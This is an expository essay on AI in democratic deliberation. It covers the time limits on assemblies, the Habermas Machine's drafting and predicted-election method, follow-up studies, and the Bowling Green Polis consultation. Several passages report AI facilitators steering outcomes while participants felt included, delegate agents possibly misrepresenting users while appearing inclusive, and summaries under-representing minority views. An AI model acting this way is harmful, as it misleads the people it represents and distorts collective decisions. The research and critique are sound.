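# Human Participation and Simulated Participants in AI-Supported Deliberation

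## Why human attention limits deliberation, and how AI can respond

Deliberation is reasoned discussion in which people weigh information and arguments before making a judgment or decision. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that collective decisions get their legitimacy from this exchange of reasons. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites the political scientist Joseph Bessette's 1980 work for this view. Juries, town meetings and citizens' assemblies all put some version of the idea into practice, and all take a good deal of their members' time. Researchers have recently built systems that use artificial intelligence for part of this work, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Some of these systems help people deliberate with one another, while others speak in people's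 place, sometimes at their request and sometimes without their knowledge.

### What deliberation adds to votes and polls

Voters and survey respondents report the views they happen to hold when asked. James Fishkin's *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019) cites a large literature showing that most people in almost every country know little about politics and pay it little attention, and that those who do pay attention tend to favour the side they already find congenial. A poll may accurately measure these views and still give a government little idea of what people would want if they had thought about the matter. Polls also have narrower faults. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that pollsters can usually ask only a few questions, that wording can sway the answers, and that respondents have no chance to discuss one another's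 views.

Deliberation changes the conditions under which people form their views by giving them balanced information, competing arguments and contact with people who disagree with them. The aim, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), is more considered individual judgment and better collective decisions. Fishkin proposes checking whether an event has achieved this by asking whether participants engaged with arguments for and against on the evidence, whether they learned anything, whether opinions changed, whether the discussion avoided distortion, and whether the reasons behind the final judgments can be identified. Opinion change is an imperfect sign on its own, because a person who hears the best opposing case and keeps the same view has also deliberated.

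Research by Michael Neblo and colleagues from 2010, cited in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, suggests that more people are willing to deliberate than most observers assume, and that frustration with ordinary politics is part of the attraction. David Moscrop (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, an interview with Fishkin, describes deliberative democracy as a model that gives ordinary citizens time, space and information. Organisers can hire space and prepare information, but the time has to come from the citizens.

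### The arithmetic of attention

If N people meet and each speaks for t minutes while everyone else listens, the meeting lasts N × t minutes and takes N²t person-minutes in total. Doubling the number of people therefore doubles the time each person spends and quadruples the total. With 1,000 people speaking for three minutes each, the meeting lasts 50 hours and takes 50,000 person-hours, even though each person speaks only once and nobody replies.

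If each speaker takes t minutes, someone who has T minutes to listen can hear T/t speakers. At three minutes per speaker, a person who listens for a full eight-hour day hears 160 people, whether the town has a thousand residents or a million.

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic version of this argument in *On Democracy* (1998). If each member gets ten minutes, a committee of ten finishes in an hour and forty minutes, an assembly of 1,000 needs 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, and an assembly of 10,000 needs more than 200 such days. Dahl derived a "law of time and numbers" from this: the more citizens a democratic unit contains, the less they can participate directly in its decisions and the more they must delegate to others. Electing representatives does not remove the time limit, because representatives have the same hours as everyone else. A member of the US House of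 Representatives who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adult constituents, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than twenty years.

Dahl warned against reading the figures too literally, since many people don't want to speak or find that someone has already made their point, and a lot of useful discussion happens outside the meeting. For a more realistic picture, he used a study of the records of 1,129 Vermont town meetings. On average, attendance peaked at 139, 45 people spoke at least once, and the meeting lasted almost four hours. Dahl estimated that the number of people who can express themselves at a single meeting is probably well under a hundred. But those who speak then become, in effect, representatives of those who listen, and nothing guarantees that the two groups are alike.

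In his lecture *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984), Dahl granted that electronic communication could in principle remove the obstacle of distance, but added that "the limits set by time are inexorable". Written contributions help somewhat, since most people read faster than others talk and can read when it suits them, but the amount to read still grows in proportion to the number of writers. Splitting the assembly into small groups helps far more. If a thousand people meet in groups of ten and each speaks for three minutes, the discussion takes only half an hour, or 500 person-hours in total. However, each person hears only nine of the other 999, and somebody or something has to report what the hundred groups said to the whole assembly.

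### Fishkin's trilemma and the minipublic

Fishkin calls the wider problem a trilemma. Supporters of democracy want mass participation, political equality, so that each voice counts the same, and deliberation, but familiar institutions tend to secure only two of the three. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each pairing. Mass voting combines participation with equality, but a voter with one ballot among millions has little reason to study the question. Online forums can combine participation with discussion, but they lack equality because access is uneven and organised interests can crowd in. Structured exercises such as Fishkin's deliberative polls protect equality and deliberation but are hard to extend to large groups.

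The loss of equality in open forums is well documented. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, reviewing research for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, report that people who join consultations open to anyone are disproportionately older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban.

The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, and nobody has proved that all three goals are incompatible. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a solution called Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to deliberate in their own communities. No country has adopted it. The usual approach, which is cheaper, is to convene a minipublic, a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study an issue and give a considered view. This openly gives up mass participation, but drawing lots preserves a form of equality because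 citizens have a roughly equal chance of being invited.

In the fourth century BC, a proposal from the Athenian Assembly became law only if a panel drawn by lot approved it after a day of hearing arguments for and against. Drawing a panel by lot also suits a modern state, because the margin of error of a random sample doesn't depend on the size of the population, provided that the population is much larger than the sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95 per cent margin of error on a proportion p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). On an evenly split question, a sample of 226 gives a margin of about 6.5 percentage points, and a sample of 90 gives about 10, for a city or for a continent.

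Real minipublics are not simple random samples because people can decline. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė describe the most common procedure, the civic lottery. Organisers post thousands of invitations to random households, up to about 30,000 for a national process. They then draw the final group from those who volunteer, so that it matches the population on age, gender, place and some measure of income or education. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė concede that the method is not statistically perfect but argue that it yields a more mixed group than any other form of recruitment. People who cannot spare several weekends still tend not to volunteer. The OECD found that organisers offered payment in 44 per cent of the cases with data, but this only partly solves the problem.

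Typical sizes and lengths come from Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the OECD's 2020 survey of 289 processes. The person-days below are the average size multiplied by the average length.

| Model | Average members | Average meeting days | Person-days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | about 1,690 | about €1.82 million |
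| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | about 140 | about €67,000 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | about 360 | no data |

The averages are rough because the costs, from a separate chapter by Česnulaitytė, rest on fewer cases than the sizes, and only six processes counted as full citizens' assemblies. Other figures are similar. The British participation charity Involve estimates in *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* that an assembly of 50 to 250 people costs £150,000 to £750,000, and in *Frequently asked questions* it budgets for a local one of about 50 people over 32 hours. Ireland has spent more than €6.8 million on five assemblies since 2016, according to official figures reported by Mc Donagh in *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. In California, Culver City (2026) counted more than 1,500 hours from the 60 residents in its first civic assembly,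 or about 25 hours each. The format is spreading despite these demands. The OECD's database now holds more than 600 examples, according to People Powered's *OECD deliberative democracy database* (2023).

A citizens' assembly or jury learns about an issue, discusses it, and makes collective recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll produces survey results. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them argue in small moderated groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Fishkin infers from the second survey what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. He calls this a "hypothetical inference" and describes it as both the merit and the vulnerability of the design. The inference fails if the sample is skewed or the conditions were poor, and even when it holds, almost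 everyone affected has not deliberated. Critics of minipublics object that citizens outside the room have to defer to people who may have changed their minds in ways those citizens would not have.

### Mediated, delegated and simulated deliberation

AI can enter this picture in three ways, which differ in how much they leave for people to do.

In mediated deliberation, people supply and judge the content themselves, and AI drafts, sorts or summarises it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements for participants to rank and criticise. In delegated deliberation, an AI agent takes part for a particular person, who instructs it and can correct it. Habermolt, a public web platform, works this way, with agents deliberating while their users are away. In simulated deliberation, AI agents stand in for people who neither take part nor review what the agents say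 for them. These are usually persona agents, which are language models prompted to answer as a person with a given profile, real or invented. They can also be digital twins, which are models built from one real person's data to predict what that person would say or choose. If that person has any control over the twin, the deliberation is delegated rather than simulated.

A mediator that condenses everyone's contributions spares participants from hearing one another out, so the time each person spends no longer grows with the number of participants. If writing an opinion and judging a draft takes twenty minutes, 1,000 people spend about 333 person-hours in total, compared with 50,000 in the full assembly. But participants then depend on the mediator to report the others' views fairly, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of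 what they produce. Full participation in a city of a million would also still require every resident to find twenty minutes for each new question.

Delegation reduces the time a person spends on each additional deliberation. Suppose a user spends an hour briefing an agent, which then joins fifty deliberations. If the user takes five minutes to check each contribution, the total is a little over five hours, compared with almost seventeen hours for fifty mediated sessions of twenty minutes each. A user who skips the checks spends only the first hour, but gives up much of the control that separates delegation from simulation. Simulation takes no time from the people whose views are at stake, and the number of "participants" depends only on the computing budget.

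*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. AI mediation keeps people involved, but human attention limits how many can take part. Simulation removes that limit but disconnects the agents from the people they represent, who cannot see, sanction or correct what the agents do. Low and colleagues present delegation as the way to close this gap. A person supplies the views, an agent acts on them, and the person can inspect and amend the result. They built Habermolt to study whether this works, and they acknowledge that delegation introduces failures of its own.

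Some of the disagreement about simulation arises because people use it for different purposes. Researchers have mostly used simulated populations to test hypotheses or explore what might happen, without basing decisions on the results. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* distinguishes two standards for such work. A simulated debate meets the normative standard if it is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons, and the descriptive standard if it resembles real deliberation closely enough for its findings to apply to real people. A simulation can do well on the normative standard and still be useless as a forecast, because real citizens are often less balanced than well-behaved agents.

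Others would limit AI's role much more strictly. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions because parts of the democratic process have value regardless of their results. It sees a possible role for them in the informal public sphere, where people seek information and hold leaders to account. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise favours platforms where AI helps citizens express and understand views but does not speak for them, partly because communities need to be able to verify that a message represents their members.

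An agent is a poor substitute for a citizen who reads, argues and votes, but Low and colleagues are comparing it with having no say at all. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* uses a similar comparison to defend online deliberation against the charge that it falls short of meeting in person. The comparison is stronger for online deliberation, because the people it brings in deliberate for themselves, whereas an absent citizen benefits from an agent only if it represents their views accurately.

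### Representativeness and legitimacy

"Representative" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A group is representative of a population when the spread of views in the group matches the spread in the population. An agent is representative of a person when it says what that person would say. Organisers of a minipublic worry only about the first kind, because members speak for themselves. When AI speaks for people, both kinds matter, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

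Suppose 100 people each have an agent, and 60 of them favour a proposal while 40 oppose it. If the agents of 20 supporters argue against the proposal and the agents of 20 opponents argue for it, the errors cancel. The tally is still 60 to 40 and matches a survey perfectly, although 40 of the 100 people have an agent arguing the opposite of what they believe. Conversely, if only enthusiasts sign up, every agent may be faithful to its user while the group is very unlike the public. Matching on demographics does not settle whether the agents are faithful or whether the group's views are representative. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note the argument that social characteristics may correlate only weakly with attitudes, which is why Climate Assembly UK also selected its members by how concerned they were about climate change.

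Legitimacy concerns whether those affected have good reason to accept a result. It depends partly on authorisation, meaning that the people concerned, or a body answerable to them, have given someone the right to speak or decide for them. Public authorities commission minipublics, and in the great majority of the OECD's cases they kept the decision for themselves and treated the recommendations as advice. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė explain that binding powers would raise a question about the standing of people whom nobody elected. A user who sets up an agent has authorised it, though standing permission to join any debate is much weaker authorisation than an instruction on a single issue. The people represented in a simulation have not authorised the agents to speak for them, even if a ministry commissioned the exercise.

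The other condition is that people have a chance to object. Members of an assembly can challenge one another and often publish a minority report, and the OECD expects the authority to give reasons when it rejects a proposal. Participants in mediated deliberation can reject a draft. Users of a delegated agent can correct its mistakes if they notice them. The people a simulation represents may never learn that it took place.

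Public acceptance is a separate matter, which researchers can measure by asking people. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research suggesting that non-participants see a deliberative forum as more legitimate when it is as representative and inclusive as possible. People can therefore accept a process because it looks inclusive, and agents can make a process look very inclusive. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort collective outcomes while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never notice the damage.

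## The Habermas Machine: people write and judge, AI drafts

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. It does the work of a caucus mediator, who meets each party in private and then proposes wording that all of them might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and their 2023 UK experiments with it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

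### One question, step by step

A group usually has five members, who work online and never talk to one another. They spend about fifteen minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant takes five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average is 65.
2. The machine turns the opinions into several candidate group statements, usually four.
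3. Participants rate each statement for quality and for how strongly they endorse it, then rank the statements. A ranked-choice count picks the winner.
4. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rate and rank these too.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

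Participants also record their position on each question before and after the session, so that the researchers can see whether anyone changed their mind. They know throughout that an algorithm wrote the statements.

The questions came from the researchers, not the participants. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments or unproductive discussion, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this puts the AI system in charge of the political agenda. A council using the machine could easily set its own questions, but the experiments tested the machine only on questions its designers had screened.

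### The predicted election

Each statement that participants see has won an election among drafts that are hidden from them. The machine has two parts, both built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The first, a generative model, uses the question and all the opinions to write 16 drafts. The researchers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

The second part is a much smaller reward model. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and produces a score for how much that person is likely to favour the draft. The researchers trained it on real participants' rankings, which they split into pairs. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that someone prefers draft a to draft b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

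P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Sorting the 16 drafts by score predicts how each participant would rank them.

The machine then combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. Suppose that there are only three drafts on the voting age. One would lower it to 16 ("Lower"), one would try this in local elections first ("Trial"), and one would keep it at 18 ("Keep"). The reward model predicts these rankings for five people:

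| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | Lower | Trial | Keep |
| Chloe | Trial | Lower | Keep |
| Dev and Ella | Keep | Trial | Lower |

Chloe, Dev and Ella prefer Trial to Lower, and Anna, Ben and Chloe prefer Trial to Keep, so Trial wins both comparisons 3 to 2. Under the Schulze method, a draft that beats every other draft head to head wins, so the machine returns Trial. A count that began by eliminating the draft with the fewest first choices would have dropped Trial and elected Lower.

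Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Among nine people, draft A might beat B by 7 to 2, B might beat C by 6 to 3, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then looks at chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its weakest link. A reaches C through B with a strength of 6, while C reaches A with a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 7 to 5, and wins. (With five people and three drafts, a circle of this kind always ends in a tie.)

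The method also works when two statements are nearly identical, which matters because a language model often writes the same thing twice. If the model produced two versions of Trial, each would still beat Lower and Keep by 3 to 2, and one of them would win. A simple count of first choices would split Trial's supporters between the two versions.

The machine runs this procedure four times to produce four statements, so in each round it writes 64 drafts and participants see four. The best-known example of mediated deliberation therefore contains a small simulation of its participants, because the reward model has predicted how each person would vote before anyone has voted. People then judge the four winners, which leaves them in control of the process, but they cannot choose a draft they never see. If the reward model wrongly predicted that Chloe would rank Lower first and Trial second, Lower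 would beat both rivals and Trial would be eliminated.

Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 essay that no model is likely to predict preferences perfectly. They warn that predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, in which case the machine would miscount their votes more often. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. The predicted election contributed more than any other component to the statements that groups endorsed, so it is hard to give up. In a 2024 test, the small reward model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had no training for the task. That test is too old to show how a current model would do.

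The Habermas Machine is also vulnerable to insincere participants. An explainer titled *habermas machine* reports that the researchers chose the Schulze method partly because it resists strategic voting. But in the predicted election, people influence the result through what they write, so someone could exaggerate an opinion to shift the drafts toward their view. Tessler and colleagues assume that participants are sincere and call for research on what happens when they aren't.

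### What the 2024 study found

The research involved 5,734 UK residents, most of whom came from an online crowdsourcing platform. Only the 200 who took part in a separate test at the end were a representative sample. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), an overview of AI in deliberation, incorrectly describes all 5,734 as one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus when the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and nobody has shown it would hold against professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the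 researchers adjusted for length.

A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The article's summary also reports that they were perceived as fairer, but the detailed results support this less strongly. The panel thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

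The critiques helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work in, so the researchers ran another experiment in which only some of the revised statements took account of the critiques. Groups ranked those statements higher than the others.

The study measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after deliberation, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. One person switching to the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such switch in every five groups. Participants reported moving closer to the group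 in 30 per cent of rounds and not moving in 60 per cent.

It is less clear that AI caused the rise in agreement. Agreement did not rise in a comparison group of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views was not enough. But these people did not talk to each other, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation. According to *habermas machine*, the human mediators raised agreement by about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation in general.

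For the treatment of minorities, they used a text encoder, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" on each question and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated how far each statement lay towards the minority's side:

position of statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

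Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their views had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement suited the majority, the minority criticised it, and the revision moved towards the minority's view.

This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore dissenters in small groups, but the measure is coarse because positions on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in people's stated beliefs. A statement can be at the right point between yes and no and still leave out the minority's reasons. The text moved towards the minority, but people on balance moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

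The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit with experience of running citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 representative participants. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Agreement rose about as much as before. Views shifted in a common direction on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the shifts and found none.

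### Experiments and criticism since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the study with the Habermas Machine. The closest follow-ups instead test whether a language model can help by facilitating a discussion among group members, and the results conflict.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations between charities in a live text chat. Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants consistently preferred to have it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that facilitated groups sent roughly 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a proposed choice and were more likely to vote unanimously. When the model helped members individually, the odds of a unanimous vote were about four times as high as in groups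 without its help (plausible range 1.6 to more than 10). The tasks may explain some of the difference in results, because splitting money between charities depends heavily on values, whereas the second experiment looked at how groups pooled information to reach a decision.

Parisi and colleagues also found what they call an illusion of inclusion. Participants gave inclusiveness as their main reason for liking the AI facilitators, yet participation became no more equal by either survey or transcript measures. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators had pushed the outcome in a particular direction. This makes it risky to treat the 56 per cent preference for the Habermas Machine as evidence of fairness. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg had raised a similar worry in 2025, arguing that participants may trust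 the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's summary of their response to the study, *Letter in Science (2025)*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several such critiques that endorsement is an insufficient measure, and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said.

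People who have not used these systems are warier. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen any output. Still, if sceptics stay away, the group may be unrepresentative even if the AI mediates very fairly.

### Fifteen minutes for everyone

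At fifteen minutes each, a question takes 1,000 people 250 person-hours, compared with 50,000 for the full assembly. Divided into groups of five, they would need 200 human mediators, each taking several minutes to write a statement. The machine writes one in seconds and can serve all the groups at once.

AI drafting removes the mediator as a bottleneck but not the participants, who must still read, write and come back, as Low and colleagues point out. A council that put forty questions a year to its residents would need ten hours from each of them. It could save time by dropping the second round or by having a model write people's critiques for them, but minorities got their extra weight from the critiques.

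The 200 groups would also leave 200 separate statements to combine.

### From five people to a thousand

One answer is to give the machine all 1,000 opinions at once. The experiments used at most five opinions per statement, but the amount of text that the leading models can process grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so capacity is no longer the main obstacle. Tessler and colleagues identify two other obstacles.

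The first risk is blandness. The machine looks for the draft that the group will endorse most widely, and each additional person might object to a specific claim. In a large and varied group, the safest draft may be a short one that says very little. This did not happen in the small groups. *habermas machine* reports that in one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed encouraging turnout without coercion, a compromise that no participant had mentioned. That is useful mediation, but it also means that the machine added an idea to what became the group's opinion.

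Some critics think agreement is the wrong target even when the statement has substance. Palomo Hernández argues that the design overvalues agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related objection by Volpe, who reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not a goal organisers should steer it towards. The designers reply that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement would be valuable to a decision-maker, but the experiments mostly produced statements of shared values, and a machine that selects for endorsement will not necessarily produce an account of disagreement.

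The second obstacle is checking the machine's drafts against the opinions people wrote. A member of a group of five could read the other four opinions in a minute or two if the organisers released them. A thousand opinions of average length come to 65,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read, so participants would have to trust that the machine had not invented or dropped anything.

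*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models and found that their summaries of people's opinions systematically under-represented minority positions. Its researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and had five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise sets of different sizes. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged a summary against it. The researchers used these judgments to train the automatic evaluator with which they tested the 18 models. Their finding contrasts with the Habermas Machine's weight of 0.36, but that figure comes from tiny groups whose dissenters had a chance to complain, so it should not be applied to a single summary of hundreds of opinions. Newer models may do better.

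The same research shows that having another AI check the summaries is not yet a full solution. When general-purpose language models rated the summaries, their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The specially trained evaluator reached about 0.48. Tessler and colleagues still see promise in AI assistants that point out flaws to people, and cite earlier work in which such help let people find more errors in summaries.

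### Merging tables into clusters

Tessler and colleagues' other proposal is hierarchical aggregation, which splits the task into pieces small enough for people to check. For example, a thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the ten clusters. It would write for 111 small groups in all and never process more than ten texts of one kind at a time. Participants could inspect the statements at every level and see how their table's view was carried forward or changed. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues say it needs testing.

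The proposal does not specify who judges the statements above the first level. If everyone does, and each level takes 15 minutes, each person spends 45 minutes and the total rises from 250 to 750 person-hours. The actual total would be somewhat lower because nobody needs to write a new opinion at the upper levels. A population ten times as large needs only one more level, but a million people would still have to spend 90 minutes each on a single question. If all 1,000 residents may criticise the final statement, the machine also has to process 1,000 critiques, which is the task the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

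Alternatively, each table sends one person to its cluster, and each cluster sends one to the final round. This takes about 278 person-hours in total, hardly more than a single round. But 900 people have no say above their own table, and 990 have none over the final text. This is a form of representation, so it raises the usual questions of who chooses the delegates and what happens when a delegate changes their mind. The last two rounds are a simulation if the reward model predicts what each table would accept and nobody reviews the upper levels.

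Merging in stages can also distort the result. In the worst case, if each merger simply followed the majority, 216 of 1,000 people could decide the outcome: six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes this pattern very unlikely, and the machine gives minorities some weight. But random seating also spreads out people who share a minority view. A view held by 100 of the 1,000 residents, enough to fill ten tables, will have about one supporter at each table. If most tables' statements leave it out, it will hardly reach the clusters.

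### Participants who never meet

Participants in the Habermas Machine interact only with the machine. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that finding consensus among isolated people does not count as deliberation. On this view, people discover the values behind a disagreement, and learn to respect those who hold them, through the friction of a real discussion. Sætra also notes that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or empathise with one another. Palomo Hernández similarly objects that the design confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions.

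Tessler and colleagues concede that caucus mediation largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity between participants. But they also argue that people may be franker when nobody is watching, and that no confident speaker can dominate. They leave open whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to accept the proposal and carry it out later. Personal contact probably matters more for reconciling hostile communities than for settling the text of a document. They also ask critics to consider people who are affected by a decision but would never be included in a face-to-face discussion.

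The evidence on participants' experience is mildly encouraging. In surveys after the sessions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pressured to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But people can learn what others think without coming to respect them, so the surveys cannot settle Sætra's point. The essay also cites a Stanford platform on which participants rated AI moderation about as highly as human moderation. People on that platform talk to each other by video, so the finding supports using AI to chair discussions but has little bearing on a process without conversation.

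AI can also support deliberation without replacing the conversation between people. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to examine their own views with a chatbot's help, reflect alone, or do neither before deliberating in small groups. Discussions after the chatbot sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than discussions after no reflection, and 0.27 higher than those after reflecting alone. These fairly small gains were largest in groups that disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy towards people on the other side. But the groups averaged three members, so each person typically heard from only two others, and the chatbot session took time in addition to the discussion.

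## Bowling Green: thousands of residents vote on short statements

In February 2025, people in and around Bowling Green, a fast-growing city in Kentucky, began voting online on one another's ideas for the area's next 25 years. The consultation, What Could BG Be?, required much less of each participant than the Habermas Machine does. A person could read one sentence, click "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and leave.

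Over 33 days, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times, according to the organisers' report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* puts the number of ideas they voted on at 3,940. The participants never met, but Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, calls the exercise the largest town hall in US history.

### Recruitment, sorting and publication

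Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. Its elected head, Doug Gorman, wanted a long-term plan for this growth. Innovation Engine, a local strategy firm, ran the consultation on Polis, a platform that the non-profit Computational Democracy Project maintains. Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker, software that uses Google's Gemini models to sort and summarise what people write.

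About 100 local leaders had already formed eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing and public health, and they helped spread the word. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes further outreach in churches, mosques and community spaces, along with one-to-one conversations and publicity in several languages. The organisers also signed up business owners and non-profit leaders as "listening partners", who promised to review the results.

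After voting closed, Sensemaker prompted Gemini to identify topics and subtopics and assign each statement to them. Gemini then summarised the statements in each subtopic and wrote an overview from those summaries. Sensemaker used the vote counts to find points of agreement and disagreement. Polygraph, a data visualisation studio, published the results with the full set of ideas and votes. It marked every AI-written summary with an asterisk and warned readers to verify conclusions before using them for decisions.

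### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis shows a participant an open question and one statement by somebody else. After the participant votes on the statement, another appears. Participants can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Small, Vendrov and colleagues, several of whom work on Polis, explain in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) how the software turns the votes into a map of opinion.

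The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In this invented example, 1 means agree, −1 means disagree, and a dash marks a statement the person never voted on. (A fairness ordinance is a local law against discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity.)

| Participant | Build more sidewalks | Pass a fairness ordinance | Limit new apartment blocks |
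|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| George | 1 | 1 | – |
| Hana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ivan | – | −1 | 1 |

Everyone who voted on sidewalks agreed, so that column does not help tell people apart. The other two columns separate Farah and George from Hana and Ivan. A real table may have thousands of columns, so Polis uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of statements on which votes vary most. It plots each person as a point using the top two combinations, and people who vote alike land close together.

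K-means clustering then divides the points into groups. It sets a centre for each group, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Polis picks out the statements that set each group apart and those that have support across the groups. The statements with support across groups can differ a lot from those with the most support overall. Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. If 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 69 per cent support overall. A statement with 65 per cent support in each group has less support overall but is a much better candidate for common ground.

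About 2,000 people took part in an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, in 2018. It showed two such groups, which disagreed about a fairness ordinance but both wanted better traffic flow.

### One statement in thirty

In 2025, 7,890 participants cast 1,034,868 votes, an average of about 131 each. The average participant therefore voted on about 3.3 per cent of the 3,940 statements available. If a vote takes ten seconds, 131 votes take 22 minutes, and voting on every statement would take almost eleven hours. Additional participants increase each person's workload only by writing more statements.

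Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that, with ten days to go, participants had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had cut these to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing redundant ones. Small and colleagues now advise moderators to remove only abuse and to keep near-duplicates, because small changes in wording can alter how people react and moderators may favour the phrasing they find more palatable. In Bowling Green, this would have made the list longer, so each participant would have seen an even smaller share of it.

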